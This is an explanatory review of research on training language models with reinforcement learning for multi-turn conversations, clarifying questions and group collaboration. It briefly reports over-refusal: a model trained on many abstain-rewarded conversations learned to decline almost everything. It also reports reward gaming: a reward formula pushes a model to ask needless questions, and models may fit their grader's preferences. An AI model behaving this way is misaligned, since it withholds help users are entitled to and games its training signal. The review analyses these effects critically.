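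### Why conversations are harder to train on

When a model trains on complete problems, a program can score each answer immediately. Training on conversations requires a partner, and people are too slow and expensive for the number of conversations needed, so researchers use a simulated user or another copy of the model. The reward also tends to come only at the end of the conversation, so the training method has to identify which earlier replies contributed to it.

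Suppose that, before being told that snowballs melt, a model says Jay needs three hours, and later corrects this to five. The simplest training method rewards every reply in a successful conversation equally, so it reinforces the early guess along with the correction. If the model instead asks whether any snowballs melt but then gets the arithmetic wrong, the same method discourages a good question. These errors should average out over many conversations if good questions lead to right answers more often than guesses do. But a model that almost never succeeds in long conversations gets few rewards to learn from.

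### Practice with split instructions

One answer to that last problem is to start with short conversations. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained three Qwen models on maths and programming problems using a method called RLAAR. The model starts with complete problems, then gets them in two pieces, then three, up to five. It moves on each time its average reward reaches 80% of its reward on complete problems. In about a tenth of the later training conversations, the user never supplies the last pieces, and the model receives a reward only if its final reply contains the word "Abstain".

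The main result is that Qwen3 8B kept 75.1% of its solo accuracy when the pieces of a problem arrived one at a time, up from 62.6%. To calculate this share, the researchers divided the model's accuracy in that setting by its accuracy when it got all the pieces in one message, then averaged the ratios across four tasks. The average gap between the two accuracies fell from 30 to 21 percentage points, and the average solo accuracy hardly changed.

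The training data included no database queries or software commands. The share kept still rose on both, from 61% to 81% on database queries but only from 49% to 54% on commands.

The share of training conversations that reward abstaining matters a great deal. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, kept 58.8% of its solo performance before training and 64.3% after training on conversations that never rewarded abstaining. It kept 71.9% when a tenth of the conversations rewarded abstaining, but only 27.4% when half did, because it had learned to decline almost everything. A little practice at waiting appears to help, as expected if early guesses cause the loss in performance. However, abstaining doesn't tell the user what information is missing, so this training doesn't teach the model to ask for it.

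Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, let the model guess early and train it to recover. They had GPT-4o classify failed conversations, and it traced more than 70% of the errors to the model's earlier replies. Their method trains only the last reply, which avoids the problem of crediting earlier ones. It uses conversations in which the model does worse than it does on the complete problem, and the reward is

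*R* = *V* + *S*/*G*,

where *V* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *G* is the number of attempts the training compares. *S* measures how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply if it had received the whole problem in one message. (It is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model would have given to each token.) The researchers call this an anchor, since it ties the model's behaviour in conversation to its behaviour alone.

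| Method, model and test | Solo score, before and after | Interactive score, before and after | Gap in points | Gap relative to solo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAAR, Qwen3 8B, four tasks | 80.9, 81.4 | 50.6, 60.6 | 30 to 21 | 37% to 25% |
| Anchors, Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 78.2, 75.4 | 44.3, 65.4 | 34 to 10 | 43% to 13% |
| Anchors, Llama 3.1 8B, code | 32.0, 34.3 | 22.3, 30.9 | 10 to 3 | 30% to 10% |

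This comes close to the ideal experiment. Llama's solo score in maths fell by about 3 points, which explains little of the 24-point narrowing of the gap. Training with the anchor method used only maths, yet it also narrowed the gap in programming. This effect varied by model, with the interactive programming score rising by 18 points for Qwen3 4B but by only 4 for Qwen2.5 7B.

The method also helped when the user began with wrong details and corrected them later. Qwen2.5 7B's score on such problems rose from 66.9% to 82.2%, although rewarding right answers without the anchor reached a slightly higher 83.6%. Abstaining would not help here, because the opening request looks complete.

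Perhaps the most telling result is that the training worked about as well without *V*, with only the model's own solo behaviour as a guide, although known answers were still used to choose the training conversations. A model can hardly learn new mathematics by imitating itself, so it must already have been able to solve these problems, and something in the conversation prevented it from doing so.

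### Learning to stop and ask

Neither of these methods gives a model practice at getting a missing fact from the user. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on maths problems, half of which lacked a necessary fact. On these incomplete problems, a model earned a reward for replying "insufficient information", and the reward halved with each turn it delayed. The model then received the missing fact and earned a larger reward for solving the problem. It received a penalty for saying that information was missing from a complete problem.

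Training raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's success rate on incomplete problems from 1.8% to 61.6%. Without training, a warning that something might be missing raised the rate to 21.0%. Training also raised the model's solo score on complete school maths problems from 52.0% to 69.7%, so its gains were not limited to interaction.

In the paper, the trained model noticed 91% of the gaps and solved 67% of the problems in which it had noticed one. The untrained model solved 37% of such problems. If the trained model had noticed as many gaps but solved those problems at the untrained model's rate, it would have succeeded about 34% of the time. By this estimate, a little over half of the improvement came from noticing more gaps, and the rest came from solving more of the problems afterwards.

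During this training, the model only has to say that something is missing, and a program then supplies the right fact. The model therefore gets no practice at choosing what to ask, which *QuestBench* found to be a largely separate skill.

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to ask clarifying questions by rewarding the questions directly. They used about 25,000 synthetic conversations in which a user wants to book things such as hotels and restaurants but leaves something ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4 graded each question for qualities such as relevance and clarity, so the reward didn't have to wait until the end of the conversation. The success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, even though the training didn't reward successful bookings, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

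Reinforcement learning may not have been essential. Preference training, which uses pairs of examples to make a model more likely to produce the better one, reached 45.7%, practically the same as reinforcement learning. In each pair, the worse conversation left out the question and failed. Training the model to imitate successful conversations reached only 28.8%, perhaps because such examples never show what happens when the model fails to ask.

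The success rates are hard to generalise from. Claude wrote the training conversations, graded the questions and played the user in the test, so the model may have learned to ask the sort of question that Claude grades highly and answers well. The test and training data also came from the same part of one dialogue collection.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, apply the idea to a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They found the points in its teacher's chains of thought where the next words were most uncertain, and inserted a question to the user and a reply there. After imitating these examples, the model practised with a simulated user. Its reward for a right answer, in units of the basic reward, is

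*R* = 1 + *E* × *H*, with *E* = (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1),

where *n* is the number of questions it asked, *N* is the maximum allowed, and *H* is a judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer without any questions earns 1.

On maths problems with a vague opening request, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 9.7% after imitation, then rose to 32.7% after practice. (The abstract mistakenly presents this final score as the size of the improvement.) When the model had to answer its own questions, it scored 20.8%. The untrained model could not ask questions, so missing information explains much of its low score. A fairer comparison is with the 22.9% scored by a non-reasoning model instructed to ask questions.

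The reward formula is flawed because one helpful question can double the reward, which encourages the model to ask even when the request is clear. Only the judge's rating discourages this. In a test that mixes clear and ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones but answered only 70.5% of the clear ones directly.

A helpful partner can also make the training look more general than it is. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 19.8% to 45.5% when GPT-4o mini played the user, but was only 20.1% when the model answered its own questions. GPT-4o mini scores 81.4% on this test alone, so it probably supplied much of the missing knowledge.

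### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, address the problem of credit by simulating what might follow each reply. For each reply the model might give, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue over the next turn or two, score each conversation, and use the average as that reply's reward. The score adds success at the task to a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. The question "Do any of the snowballs melt?" doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it would earn a good reward because the simulated conversations that follow it would more often reach the answer of five hours.

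The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to help simulated users with documents, programming and hard maths problems. Its maths accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, while the untrained model reached 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is relative to the best untrained results and amounts to 2 to 4 points on each task. The paper doesn't report how well the models did alone, so the gap between solo and interactive performance could have changed by more or less than this.

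Chen, Zhang and colleagues later tested CollabLLM on split instructions and found no benefit. It scored 43.3% in maths, against 44.3% for the original Llama, and its solo score was slightly lower too. This may be because the simulated user in that test keeps revealing facts whatever the model says, so asking questions gains little. Still, the result suggests that a model can improve in one kind of conversation without improving in another.

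CollabLLM's questioning carried over to a new task. After training on programming, the model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous reading questions, up from 16.3%. But it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

Unlike most of this work, the study included a sizeable test with real users, in which 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original Llama, and reported 17.6% higher satisfaction. These results are encouraging, and the participants took no part in the training, but they rated their own documents and nobody else checked the quality. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. *Reasoning While Asking* also reports that people preferred its model, but its eight participants all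 belonged to the research group.

### Learning from dialogue games

A conversation between two models can supply the reward without a judge if it is a game with a clear result. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, used seven clembench games for training, including Taboo, Private/Shared and versions of the word-guessing game Wordle, and kept eight others for testing. They compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B:

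- imitation of about 7,000 successful games by other models;
- preference training, which followed the imitation and used pairs of good and bad moves;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model plays each game eight times and the group-relative update favours the better attempts.

They also measured formal competence, logical reasoning, social and emotional understanding, and performance on general benchmarks.

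| Training | Trained games | Unseen games | Formal | Logical | Social | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 57.2 | 41.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 59.5 | 30.0 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 33.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 38.5 | 59.5 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 33.9 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 57.5 | 41.5 |

Imitation doubled the score on the trained games but slightly lowered it on unseen ones, and the general score fell by 12 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score on unseen games most, by 9.3 points, and changed each of the other four scores by less than a point. This suggests that the model learned something about interaction that ordinary tests of language and reasoning don't detect. The experiment doesn't measure the gap, since nobody tested the model on the same problems alone.

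About two-thirds of the model's gain on unseen games came from finishing more of them within the rules, and the rest came from better play. Its score for following instructions given in a single message did not improve (76.9 before training, 76.7 after). So the model may have become better at keeping to a set of rules over several turns, which is useful in conversation but falls well short of understanding a partner.

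The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation might also be limited to small models. When the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate successful games, its score on unseen games rose from 47.4 to 54.4, but its general score fell from 60.6 to 44.9. They lacked the resources to try reinforcement learning at that size.

### Training for a group's answer

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, trained a larger and newer model, Qwen 3.6 27B, in a group with three even bigger models that stayed fixed. The groups debated, merged the best of several answers, or chose among answers that the models produced separately.

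The researchers want to reward the model for what it adds, which is the group's score with it minus the group's score without it. Running every question twice would be expensive, but the group-relative update makes this unnecessary. If *r* is the reward for one attempt and *b* is the score of the group without the model on the same question, then

(*r* − *b*) − mean(*r* − *b*) = *r* − mean(*r*),

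because *b* is the same for every attempt. The method can therefore simply reward the group's final answer, and it gives equal credit to everything the model wrote along the way.

The group's score rose by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points across eight tasks, depending on how the group worked. Training the same model to answer correctly on its own raised the group's score by at most 2.9 points, and sometimes lowered it. On one set of multilingual questions, solo training raised the model's own score by 6.2 points but lowered the group's by 3.6, which is direct evidence that training a model to reason alone can make it a worse partner.

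The reverse experiment is harder to interpret, because training for the group's answer also raised the model's solo score, by 5.3 points on average. Better solo reasoning could therefore explain much of the group's gain, though results on new tasks suggest it doesn't explain all of it. On a set of olympiad problems not used in training, the group scored 7.5 points higher with this model than with the untrained one, and 20 to 25 points lower with models trained to answer alone. However, the set may be small. The reported differences are all multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a set of about 40 problems, and the 7.5-point gain would then amount to only three problems.

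Feng and colleagues also compared how well many models do alone with how much they add to a group, and found no significant correlation in 12 of 15 settings. Even an excellent model adds little to a group that can already solve the same problems, so this result doesn't have to mean that strong models collaborate badly. A model can help by explaining its working or spotting a mistake, but because every member of these groups sees the whole question, it never has to find out something that only another member knows.
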